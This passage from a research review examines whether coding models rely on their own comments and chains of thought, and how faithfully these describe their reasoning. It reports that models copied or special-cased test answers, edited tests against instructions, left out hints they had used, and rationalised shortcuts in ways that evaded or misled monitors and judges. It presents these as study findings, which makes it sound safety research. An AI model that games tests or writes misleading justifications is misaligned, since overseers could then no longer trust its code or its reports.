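The three models with the largest losses normally devoted 39% to 59% of their output tokens to comments, mostly full-line ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that these models depend on comments they write before the code. Removing comments made no significant difference for the other ten models, which suggests that they mostly didn't rely on them. However, two of those ten, Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash, only partly followed the instruction to leave out comments. About a quarter of their output was still comments, so the test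 provides little evidence about whether they rely on them.

Telling a model not to write comments is a less precise test than editing them, because the instruction also changes the prompt, and that alone may lead the model to write a shorter or different program. A cleaner experiment would stop a model just after it had written its own comment, change one step in the comment, and let it continue. *Talking to Itself While Coding* does this only with comments the model did not write. It gives good reason to think that some models rely on their own comments, but it does not measure how accurately those comments describe what the model did.

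### Names and comments as input

Names, like a model's own comments, can affect the code it writes next, and a model often inherits names from existing files. In the following experiments, the names and comments mostly came from outside the model, so the experiments test how models respond to text they are given. Because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, names it chose itself are likely to affect later lines too, but the experiments do not test this directly.

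The experiment closest to code-writing is by Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built a renaming framework called Face/Off. They asked four models to complete functions from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The models saw each function's first line and the start of its body, with no description of what it should do. The researchers renamed the function and its variables consistently, using neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var0` in one version and names from an unrelated function in another.

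| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with placeholders than with the original names, so it evidently didn't need those names. Misleading names still lowered its score by almost 29 points, so corrupting a cue again had a very different effect from deleting it.

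In one case, the original function computed a mean absolute deviation, the average distance of some numbers from their mean. The code given to the model already calculated the mean. With the original names or placeholders, GPT-3.5-turbo finished the function correctly. When the function was called `even_odd_count` and the mean was stored as `even_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference. When the original function and variable names were swapped, so that the mean was stored as `mean_absolute_deviation`, its code just returned that variable.

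These are single examples, chosen because the model failed after the renaming. But another test also shows misleading names drawing models towards the wrong meaning. Shen and colleagues showed models a function with two descriptions, one correct and one of the function that the misleading names came from. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct description 99.0% of the time with either the original names or placeholders, but only 76.1% of the time with misleading names. If renaming had only confused the model, placeholders should have lowered its accuracy too.

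Names matter much less when the nearby code determines the answer. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determined it. Replacing the original names with placeholders or misleading names made no significant difference. Names therefore probably have the most influence when the rest of the code leaves the most undetermined, such as in a half-written function.

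Names may also help a model retrieve code it has seen before rather than derive a solution. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed identifiers in existing programs and asked models to summarise the code. On a collection of realistic Python classes, renaming lowered GPT-4o's score for summarising a whole class from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. It recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper from the original names, but after the renaming it described the updates to the grid line by line without identifying the game. On competition solutions, where variables tend to have names like `n` and `s` anyway, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

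Le and colleagues then asked models to predict what programs would output, a task in which names should not matter. Most scores still fell when the names were changed. GPT-4o's score on 96 competition solutions fell from 82.9% to 68.7% when every name became a string of nearly identical characters, but only to 82.3% when the names were misleading. Some of the drop may therefore have come from names that were hard to tell apart, and the sample was small.

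Their most revealing test used new inputs for the same programs, chosen so that the right answers differed from those in the original datasets. On the competition programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old answer 9 times with the original names, 5 times with the near-identical names and 3 times with misleading ones. The counts are low, but they fit the idea that a familiar name sometimes prompts a model to retrieve a remembered answer instead of working through the code. So a sensible name can be a sign of recall as easily as of understanding, and may even have triggered the recall.

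Misleading comments lower models' accuracy more than missing names do. *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang et al., 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about what a short Python program would return. The study inserted comments that contradicted the code, or plausible but false hints about the answer. When the models had to answer immediately, contradictory comments lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points and false hints by 11.1. Replacing the names in the code with placeholders lowered it by 4.6. On the questions from LiveCodeBench, false hints lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 32 points.

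Telling the models to ignore the comments barely helped when they answered directly. GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 64.5% on clean code to 45.7% with contradictory comments, and the instruction raised it only to 45.9%. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped more. On average, the models lost 24% of their original accuracy to contradictory comments without it and 15% with it. With false hints, they lost 20% without it and 6% with it.

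Models trained to reason at length had mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 lost at most 2.3 points to false hints, but used more than twice as many reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, lost 13 points on one set of questions and 28 on the other. QwQ-32B was usually not misled by the hints, but in 4 of 479 tasks it got stuck in a loop. In one of these, it calculated the right answer, but the false hint then led it to express doubt and eventually write "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

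When Lam and colleagues reversed the task and asked models for an input that would produce a given output, contradictory comments didn't lower accuracy on average. Many inputs are acceptable in that task, and the comments sometimes pointed the models to a shortcut that happened to work. Accuracy therefore doesn't fully measure how much a model relies on comments.

Nearly all the models in these reading experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Lam and colleagues found that larger and newer versions were generally less sensitive, so the effects may not be the same size in current models. Using names is also reasonable, since they are usually informative. It becomes a problem when a name and the code disagree, as in the study where Claude Opus 4.6 kept planted names.

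### Comments inside the network

In all these experiments, the evidence of influence comes from what a model writes. *Inside Out* (Imani, Moshirpour and Ahmed, 2025) looked at the numbers inside three related 32-billion-parameter models: the general Qwen2.5, a version specialised in code, and the reasoning model QwQ.

They took Java files with comments, made copies without them, and ran both through each model. At each of the model's 64 layers, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal activations whether the file had comments. Trained on only about 15 pairs of files, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time at the typical layer. Classifiers could also detect particular kinds of comment. Javadocs, the formal descriptions that Java programmers put above classes and methods, were easier to detect than short notes inside the code.

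A classifier of this kind defines a direction in the network's activations, from "no comments" towards "comments". Imani and colleagues shifted the activations along that direction while the model worked on a task, without changing the input text. They could make the activations for a file with comments resemble those for a file without them, or the reverse. Across three tasks (completing code, revising it after a review, and translating it), the change in performance ranged from a 90% fall to a 67% rise, relative to the original score.

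The range doesn't support a precise conclusion. The 67% rise occurred when the general model translated Java into Python with its internal signal for Javadocs suppressed. Only 12 of the translation programs had Javadocs, and going from three correct translations to five would produce that figure. The same change made the code-specialised model worse. Imani and colleagues considered earlier work on the method sufficient and did not push the activations in random directions for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is specific to comments and how much would follow from any disturbance of the same size.

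The classifiers show only that the models' activations reliably differ between files with and without comments. Even that difference may partly reflect other things that change when comments are removed, such as the length of the file. Detecting that a comment is present also doesn't show whether the model used its content. In a separate test of ten tasks on the same code, the internal signal for comments was strongest when the models had to summarise code and weakest when they had to complete it, which is the task most like writing a program and so the most relevant here.

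### Working written in comments

A model that must answer with code alone, and has no separate chain of thought, has few places to put its working except comments. Suppose it begins the coin function like this (another invented example):

```python
def min_coins(coins, amount):
    # Take the largest coin that fits, then repeat.
    # Wait, that fails for coins 1, 3, 4 and amount 6: it gives 4+1+1, not 3+3.
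    # Build a table of the best answer for each amount instead.
```

The usual alternative explanations are weaker for these comments, because a maintainer has little use for a record of an abandoned idea and style guides don't ask for one. The correction also comes before any code, so it could affect what the model writes next. A researcher could test this by changing the second comment to "This always works" and seeing whether the model then writes the faulty method.

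Even so, the model may not have needed to write what looks like working. Models learn from a lot of text in which people, or other models, correct themselves with words like "wait", and a model could reproduce that style after its network had already selected the table.

*Talking to Itself While Coding* tested 14 models with a prompt telling them to reason in comments throughout the code. Only GPT-5.4-Nano improved significantly, from 59.6% to 64.8%. It had also lost 13.6 points when forbidden to comment, so it may well do some of its reasoning in comments. GPT-OSS-120B, which normally reasons in a separate channel, fell from 69.1% to 55.2% when told to reason in comments, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini fell by 9.3 points. The experiment did not switch separate thinking on and off, so it can't show whether models reason in comments instead when separate thinking is unavailable.

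A forum post, *Did I Catch Claude Cheating?*, describes Claude working through a problem in code comments without being told to. Its author had given Claude a tool for checking digital signatures. Claude sent the tool a Python script that opened with a block of comments about how to encode the data. One line began "Actually, looking at the JSON" and another "Wait". The comments ended with the conclusion that the text needed a particular encoding, and the next line of code imported the library for it.

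Claude's separate thinking was switched on at the time, so it could have reasoned there instead of in the comments. The author suggests that a fault in Anthropic's interface might be responsible, or that Claude might have learned to put risky thoughts where nobody would audit them, but tests neither idea. Anyone who opens a submitted script can read its comments, so they are a poor place to hide risky thoughts. Claude may instead have met a problem while writing the script and worked on it there. The post is one user's anecdote, so it shows that such comments can occur, but not how often they do or whether the import would have followed without them.

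## How reliable are models' written accounts of their own reasoning?

Researchers have tested the reliability of chains of thought much more often than that of code comments, mostly with multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. How well their results apply to code depends on how similar comments are to chains of thought.

### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

Two experiments from 2023 set the pattern for most later work. In one, Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the change. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the position in their chains of thought,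 and instead justified whatever answer they gave.

Lanham and colleagues altered a model's chain of thought to see whether its answer changed. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 chains per question, averaging four sentences each. In one test, they cut the chain off early and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. After they changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% and picked 4.67% from the options.

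The model relied on its written reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. On algebra word problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, and on the easiest of these the model scored 96% with or without it. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on the text when it has trouble doing the task without it. Consistent with this, smaller models often relied on their reasoning more than larger ones did, and models relied on it less for easier addition problems.

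They also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same extra room for computation but no content. Accuracy didn't improve, so the benefit of a chain of thought came from its content.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers at Anthropic repeated the biased-prompt experiment on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025). They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or fake metadata containing the answer. They then counted how often a model that had used the hint acknowledged it in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For a group of hints that included a message about "unauthorized access" to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint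 were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

One kind of hint, a Python function that supposedly grades the answer, closely resembles what a coding model would see. The function consists of the line `return answer == "A"`. According to *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, an earlier Anthropic test found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned this hint 0% of the time, compared with 60% for a hint citing an expert's opinion. METR found that such differences were sensitive to small changes in how the hint was presented.

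METR also found a flaw in the earlier test, which treated any switch from a wrong answer to a right one as proof that the model used the hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 questions twice without hints, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers on the second try. Some chains of thought labeled "unfaithful" may therefore have left out the hint because the model didn't use it. Anthropic's later study adjusted for guessing, though METR doubts that the adjustment works in every case.

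Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. In those cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so Anthropic's 25%, measured on one model with one set of hints, is weak evidence about language models in general. Young had earlier applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

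In the result most relevant to code comments, a keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but in only about 28.6% of the answer text that followed. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in the answer. Answers may also leave out the hint because they are shorter and people who ask science questions usually want to read about the science. The search can also count thinking text that mentions the hint without saying that it changed the answer. Whatever the cause, someone who read only the answers would usually have found no sign of the hint.

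### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are unusual in prompts, and models may describe their reasoning better without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested this with ordinary comparisons in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked, for example, whether one film came out before another, then separately asked the same question with the films swapped. They used 7,400 such pairs of questions and had each model answer every question ten times.

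A pair counted as unfaithful if the model gave the same answer to both questions in at least 15 of the 20 runs and the error fit a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. In the 2025 version of the paper, the rates included these:

| Model | Pairs classed as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 16.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% |
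| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 3.2% |

In one pair of questions about film release dates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered "yes" in all 25 runs of one version and 23 of 25 runs of the other. It justified these answers by giving one film different release dates, and further checks showed that it could not produce the correct date. Other models kept their facts consistent but changed their arguments, for example by using a city's narrow boundaries to argue that it was smaller and its wider boundaries to argue that it was larger.

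Each chain looks reasonable when read alone, and the problem appears only when the two are compared. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that they haven't settled whether the answer shapes the reasoning or the reasoning produces the answer. A change in wording might alter which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead it to its answer. The researchers think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean towards "yes" or "no" inside the models before the reasoning began.

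Letting a model think for longer doesn't always make its written reasoning more faithful. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit from 1,024 to 64,000 thinking tokens, its rate of unfaithful reasoning went up. With the lower limit, the model had often declined to answer for lack of information, whereas with the higher one it sometimes kept going until it had invented a reason for an answer.

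They also found errors that models corrected without mentioning them. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o set up the equation y = 2 × y, which is useless here, and a step later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140. A program can show the same pattern when a comment gives a wrong formula and the line beneath it uses the right one. Such a mismatch is good reason to think that the model didn't get the line by following the comment.

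### Incomplete or false?

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that findings like these show a systematic problem, and that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of a model's decision without further checks. They estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model.

In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava replied with *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They point out that a network does many things in parallel while a chain of thought is a single line of prose, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. They reproduced the usual result on three small models, with the hint test classing at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. They then examined those chains in other ways.

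One of their methods, causal mediation analysis, separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act on the answer directly, or it can change the chain of thought, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(prompt, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading a certain prompt and chain. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, original chain) − *p*(original prompt, original chain)

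indirect effect = *p*(original prompt, hinted chain) − *p*(original prompt, original chain)

where the hinted chain is the one that the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for every model and every set of questions. The chains were therefore doing some of the work. When metadata stated the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger, which fits the idea that the model took the answer and then wrote a justification.

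This is good evidence that chains of thought affect models' answers, but it is less reassuring for a reader who wants to know about the hint. Suppose a model writes "inputs are always small, so a lookup table is enough" above a function, and would not have written the table without that comment. The comment affected the code, but the model may have written it only because it could see the tests, which the comment doesn't mention.

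Zaman and Srivastava also measured the chance that at least one of several chains mentions the hint. With 16 chains, this chance approached 90% for one model on the professor hint but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But the chance rises with more samples whenever a single chain has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each chain independently had a 13% chance, the chance for 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads only one chain would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the metadata hint and one that marked answers with black squares, extra samples made little difference, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that this looks like genuine unfaithfulness.

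In a 2026 revision, Barez and colleagues answer that hint tests may overstate the problem but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. They also concede that a chain of thought can be faithful without putting every internal computation into words. They call a rationalised bias "actively misleading", but they consider a chain that omits a shortcut "lossy, not false" and useful if someone validates it. They now count 217 of 1,000 papers that rest a central claim on chains of thought as interpretation.

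The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that chains of thought carry information and that reading one is not enough to verify it. They mostly disagree about how much to worry about omissions, which depends on what a reader wants to know.

### Reasoning that needs the text

A chain of thought can serve as computation, which the model uses to reach an answer it couldn't otherwise reach, or as post-hoc rationalisation. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes the two causally, with information passing from the prompt through the chain to the answer in computation, but straight from prompt to answer in rationalisation. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that computation is much safer for anyone monitoring a model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites them for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it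 to perform well. A single chain can contain both, since a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

The hint experiments mostly tested hints that a model can use without a chain of thought, such as "the answer is A". METR therefore made hints that were harder to use. One was a fake record of a code change in which the answer was the length of a 54-character string plus 4,002. METR asked each model to solve its 131 hints without a chain of thought, and classed a hint as requiring one if the model gave the right answer a probability of 1% or less.

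The questions were competition-style maths problems that the model had failed on all ten attempts without help, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint. In 21,272 runs with hints that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor said that it was using a hint, and those three may have been labelling errors.

For that result, METR counted a chain as faithful if it contained every major step, even if it was wrong about where the steps came from. In METR's example, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The arithmetic came from a hint and the dream is made up, but the chain passes because it includes the arithmetic. When METR instead checked whether the models disclosed using a hint, they did not do so reliably, even with difficult hints. So when a model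 needs to write out steps to solve a problem, its chain tends to show those steps, but it may not show why the model took them.

METR then had OpenAI's o3 read the chains and guess in which ones the model had used a hint. It flagged 99.3% of those and 3.8% of the others. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 26, which would raise a 50% belief that the model used a hint to 96%, but a 1% belief only to about 21%. The runs without hints used easier problems, which may have helped o3 tell them apart. METR also had to push the models hard to get them to use the hints, so the chains may be more revealing than usual.

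This probably doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because different things were hard in the two experiments. In METR's experiment, the hint itself was hard. In Anthropic's, the question got harder while the hint stayed as easy as before, so the model had more reason to use the hint and no more need to write about it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested difficulty by corrupting a single step in a chain and making the model continue from there. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model:

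| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answer after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the school maths and statements in the other two sets, but the pattern held when they made the same kinds of change across tasks. Changes to statements misled the model on only 6.5% of the school maths runs, while changes to numbers misled it on 64.5% of runs with harder arithmetic. A model trained for reasoning followed fewer errors overall, and difficulty affected it less. Jia and Mu note that they measured only whether the text affects the answer, not whether it describes the model's computation.

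### When the test changes the answer

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, gives reasons to think that a model may be using a written step even when changing that step leaves the answer unchanged. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model, add three-digit numbers step by step. This task is useful because the model may be able to do it without written steps, so it could be using its steps or merely writing them down.

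The researchers altered a digit in one step and looked at what the model wrote next. On average, the next number followed from the altered digit 39.3% of the time. At the last step, where the model only had to copy the sum from its working, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one. When it wrote the original sum, it must have had that answer available from somewhere other than the altered sentence.

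They then let the model continue freely and labelled 60 continuations by hand. In 73.3%, the model pointed out the error and corrected it. In 3.3%, it followed the error to a wrong answer. In 13.3%, it carried the error through its working but still gave the right answer. In the remaining 10%, it compensated for the error with an extra step. For example, after the researchers changed the start of 252 + 175 to 252 + 500, the model appended "− 325" and arrived at the correct 427. That step is valid arithmetic, but its only purpose is to reach a number the model seems to have had already.

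The open corrections are harder to interpret. The model may have rechecked the sum, or it may have detected that its working no longer led to an answer it already had. In both cases, the text contains a "Wait" and a new calculation.

To find out how the model behaves when no step is altered, Kang and colleagues recorded its attention patterns, which determine how it draws on earlier text, during ordinary additions. They then forced the model to keep those patterns while reading an altered step. It followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to shift and 14.7% when it was forced to use patterns from other altered runs. The model apparently relies on the step in normal use but stops doing so when the number looks wrong.

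Forcing an attention pattern also interferes with the model, so 73.3% doesn't accurately measure normal reliance either. The experiments also cover only one simple task. But they show that changing the text can make a step look unused when the model normally relies on it. Likewise, if a researcher corrupts a comment and the model still writes the correct program, the model may have been using the original comment and ignored the corrupted one. If the program does change, that is stronger evidence, at least that a comment in that position can influence the model.

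### From chains of thought to comments

None of these experiments measured comments in code, so extending their results to comments requires an argument. The optimistic argument is that when a model can't reach a result without writing out intermediate steps, those steps appear in the text before the result. A model writes the comment above a function before the function itself, so for a difficult function, the comment should show how the model worked it out.

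The position of the comment is weaker evidence than it seems if the model has a chain of thought, because the model may have picked a method, checked it and drafted the code there before writing the comment. The comment can still report the method correctly, but the model no longer needs to write it to produce the code. The argument from position is stronger for a model with no separate chain of thought, such as one that must return only code.

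Difficulty also depends on the model and the step. The coin problem would be hard for a beginner, but a model that can recall the solution needs no written working. As models improve, they can do more without writing it down, so a comment that an older model needed to solve a problem may be optional for a newer one. A long program can also be difficult as a whole even though most of its lines are easy.

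Special-casing is troubling because copying three expected values out of the user's tests is about as easy as reading `return answer == "A"`, and models often left that kind of influence out of their chains of thought. A more elaborate hack, such as code that detects when a test is running and alters the score, might well require intermediate reasoning. METR makes this point about reward hacking and expects the reasoning to be visible in the chain of thought. It need not appear in the comments, though, because a model with a chain of thought can reason there, and a model without one can do some of the reasoning in the code itself, for instance by writing a small helper function first and building on it.

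Comments are also usually short. Short reasoning can still play a causal role, since the chains that Lanham and colleagues tested averaged four sentences and some changed the answer most of the time. But METR's near-perfect result depended on the text containing every major step. The comment "dynamic programming" names a method but gives no steps, so it could not meet that standard however the model arrived at the code. A comment that works through a counterexample to the greedy method comes much closer.

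Finally, comments are part of what the model delivers to a reader, and in that respect they are more like Young's answer text than the thinking text. METR suggests that training on outputs pushes models to make them informative, which could make outputs more faithful than reasoning on average, but that it also gives models more opportunity to learn to mislead in them. A simpler difference is that comments are meant to explain the code to whoever maintains it, and a good comment can do that without mentioning how the model came to write the code.

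The finding that carries over most safely to code is therefore that a missing disclosure is weak evidence against copying. Suppose comments disclosed copied test answers 28.6% of the time, the rate at which Young's models acknowledged hints in their answers, and never claimed copying that hadn't happened. A function with no such comment would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.714 for copying versus not copying. A reviewer who initially put the probability of copying at 50% should lower it only to about 42%.

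## How much does finished code show compared with the chain of thought?

A reviewer usually sees only the model's program, its comments and perhaps a short summary. The developer who runs the model may also have its chain of thought and, if the model used tools, a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from the material they have. It depends on the property as well as the material, so the same model can be easier to monitor for some properties than for others.

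The stored answers in the coin function are enough to show that it special-cases the tests, but only the chain of thought could show whether the model first tried to write the general algorithm. If the model had instead copied a correct solution from a file that the user told it not to open, the finished code would look like any other correct solution. The chain of thought might or might not mention the file, but the log would show the model opening it.

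### When the reasoning and the code disagree

An observer who has both texts can check them against each other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, collected 1,023 chains of thought together with the code that followed each one. The models were o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Each attempted 341 tasks from real software projects, of which 230 asked for a single Python function and 111 for a new feature. Tests determined whether the code worked, and human annotators judged whether the reasoning was correct. Adding up the counts for the three models gives:

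| | Code passed the tests | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged correct | 185 | 56 |
| Reasoning judged flawed | 25 | 757 |

The code failed in 56 of the 241 cases with correct reasoning, or about 23%. (Zhang and colleagues give 18.5%, which doesn't match their own counts.) Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to models not following the steps they had just written. Another 25 programs worked despite flawed reasoning, which is 11.9% of all the working programs. Zhang and colleagues think the models used their general knowledge to correct the mistakes as they wrote the code. Even if they're wrong about that, the models can't have produced those 25 programs simply by carrying out the written steps.

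Even so, the reasoning looks like good evidence of whether the code works. Annotators judged the reasoning correct for 88% of the passing programs and 7% of the failing ones, a likelihood ratio of almost 13. That ratio is probably too high, because the annotators could see the reference solution and the error messages when they assessed the reasoning behind failed programs. Their verdicts matched the test results for all 230 of DeepSeek-R1's function tasks, which suggests that this information may have influenced them. A reviewer without test results would probably find flawed reasoning harder to recognise.

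Flawed reasoning can still be faithful. Zhang and colleagues traced 53.6% of the problems to requests that were unclear or left out something the model needed. In those cases, the model may have guessed wrong, written the guess in its chain of thought and implemented it.

One of their examples shows why the code is the better guide to what the program does. The task was to remove the trailing path separator (a slash or backslash) from each string in a list. The model's chain of thought included a step to remove the trailing separator from any string that ended with one. If a string ends with two separators, that step could mean removing one or both. The code removed both, but the correct behavior was to remove only one. Someone who read only the chain of thought could not have known how many the code would remove. The description at the top of the function didn't help, since it largely repeated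 the wording of the prompt.

Agreement between the code and the chain of thought is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the model may have chosen the program first and then written reasoning to match.

### When both texts leave out the same thing

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built a case in which neither the code nor the reasoning revealed the shortcut. They trained small Qwen models on algorithmic coding problems and put a solution to each problem in the prompt. The prompt told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it used the planted solution, but training rewarded any program that passed the tests. A copied solution would be a working, general program, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to the code.

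Wang and colleagues tested which answers depended on copying by replacing the planted solution with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed. They also had a 32-billion-parameter model read the chains of thought for signs of cheating. When it monitored a 3-billion-parameter model, its F1 score stayed below 0.1, where 1 is perfect. The researchers explain that the smaller model rationalised the copied answer, so its reasoning read like an ordinary derivation.

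Their alternative, called TRACE, ignores what the reasoning is about and measures how early the model could have stopped. They cut the chain of thought at several points, as Lanham and colleagues did, and score the answer that the model gives at each one. If *r*(*p*) is the average reward when the model has only the first fraction *p* of its reasoning, then

TRACE score = ∫₀¹ *r*(*p*) d*p*

which is the area under the curve of reward against reasoning used. Suppose one model's program fails every test until it has 80% of its reasoning, then passes them all. Its score is 0.2. A model that can already write a passing program with 10% of its reasoning scores 0.9, so most of its text came after the point where it needed any. Wang and colleagues flag an answer if its score is above the average for the same model before the training that taught it to cheat.

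On the planted coding solutions, TRACE reached an F1 score of about 0.6, much higher than the monitor that read the reasoning, but it still made many errors. On maths problems with planted answers, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. On these maths problems, the monitor relied mostly on logical errors in the reasoning, so it did best when the rationalisation was clumsy.

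An early answer isn't proof of copying, because a model that remembers the standard solution to the coin problem could also write it almost at once. Wang and colleagues say their method suits tasks that require real exploration, and that a habit of reasoning for too long raises the score even when nothing is wrong. The comparison with the earlier version of the model is also valid only if that version wasn't already cheating. The experiments used small models and loopholes the researchers had planted, and they don't show how often current models rationalise copied code.

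Cheating was easier to detect when the shortcut was harder to use, as METR's experiments with hard hints would suggest. When Wang and colleagues disguised a planted maths answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the model had to do some working to use it, and a monitor with 72 billion parameters could often catch the cheating from the reasoning. The monitor did poorly when the prompt stated the answer outright. Copying a finished program is closer to using an answer stated outright than to working one out from a calculation.

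In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave full reward to any program that passed the tests or contained the keyword `else`, which introduces the branch a program takes when a condition is false. Models could then earn the reward by adding pointless `else` statements. A reader might take the extra branch as a sign that the model had considered a second case. The researchers note that these programs were often logically implausible, which made them easier for a monitor to catch. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, skipped its chain of thought entirely in this setting, leaving only the code to inspect.

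### How judges respond to a justification

Seeing the chain of thought can also make an observer's judgement worse if the observer accepts a bad explanation in it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created a large set of programs known to be cheating and tested whether models could recognise them. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the description implied that a function should return 2 for certain inputs, but the altered test expected 3. The instructions told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any submission that passed the tests had therefore broken the instructions.

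GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was changed, but only 2.9% of those based on short competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 then judged transcripts of the successful attempts. They recognised 86–89% of the cheating on the competition problems. On the larger projects, Sonnet 4 recognised 42–50% and Opus 4 57–65%.

It isn't clear how often the judges raised false alarms. They also flagged some transcripts from the unaltered tasks, but when Zhong and colleagues checked a sample of these by hand, most showed cheating too.

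In several published examples, the models' own comments strongly suggested that the code was written to pass tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that behaved differently for one test, under a comment that named the test and described the code as special handling for it. GPT-5 rigged a comparison to succeed with any text, and commented that this was "to satisfy tests expecting flexible equality". Comments like these are unusually strong evidence, because house style and habit don't explain why a general solution would name one particular test.

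The reasons given in other comments were accurate but incomplete. In a test of a Python library, the altered line required that an object and its copy hold different versions of a class, although Python keeps only one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the line and commented, correctly, that the two could not differ. This was probably also why the model thought the test was wrong. But the model didn't mention that it had been told not to edit the tests, which a reader would need to know to judge the change.

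Some justifications misled the judge, Claude Opus 4. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to update a database connector to use the new names for two settings instead of the outdated ones. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both. Opus 4.1 wrote that the code should maintain "backward compatibility", meaning that older programs should keep working, and gave the outdated name priority. The judge accepted this because the reason was plausible and the finished code supported both names. It missed that preferring the outdated name defeated the purpose of the task, although the code made the order of priority clear.

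Zhong and colleagues say they can't tell whether Opus 4.1 invented the justification to excuse the cheat or misunderstood the task. They also don't report whether judges missed cheating more often when it came with a justification, so the example shows only that a justification can mislead a judge. The overall gap between short problems and large projects could have other causes, such as the difficulty of following changes across many files.

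### Actions with and without the reasoning

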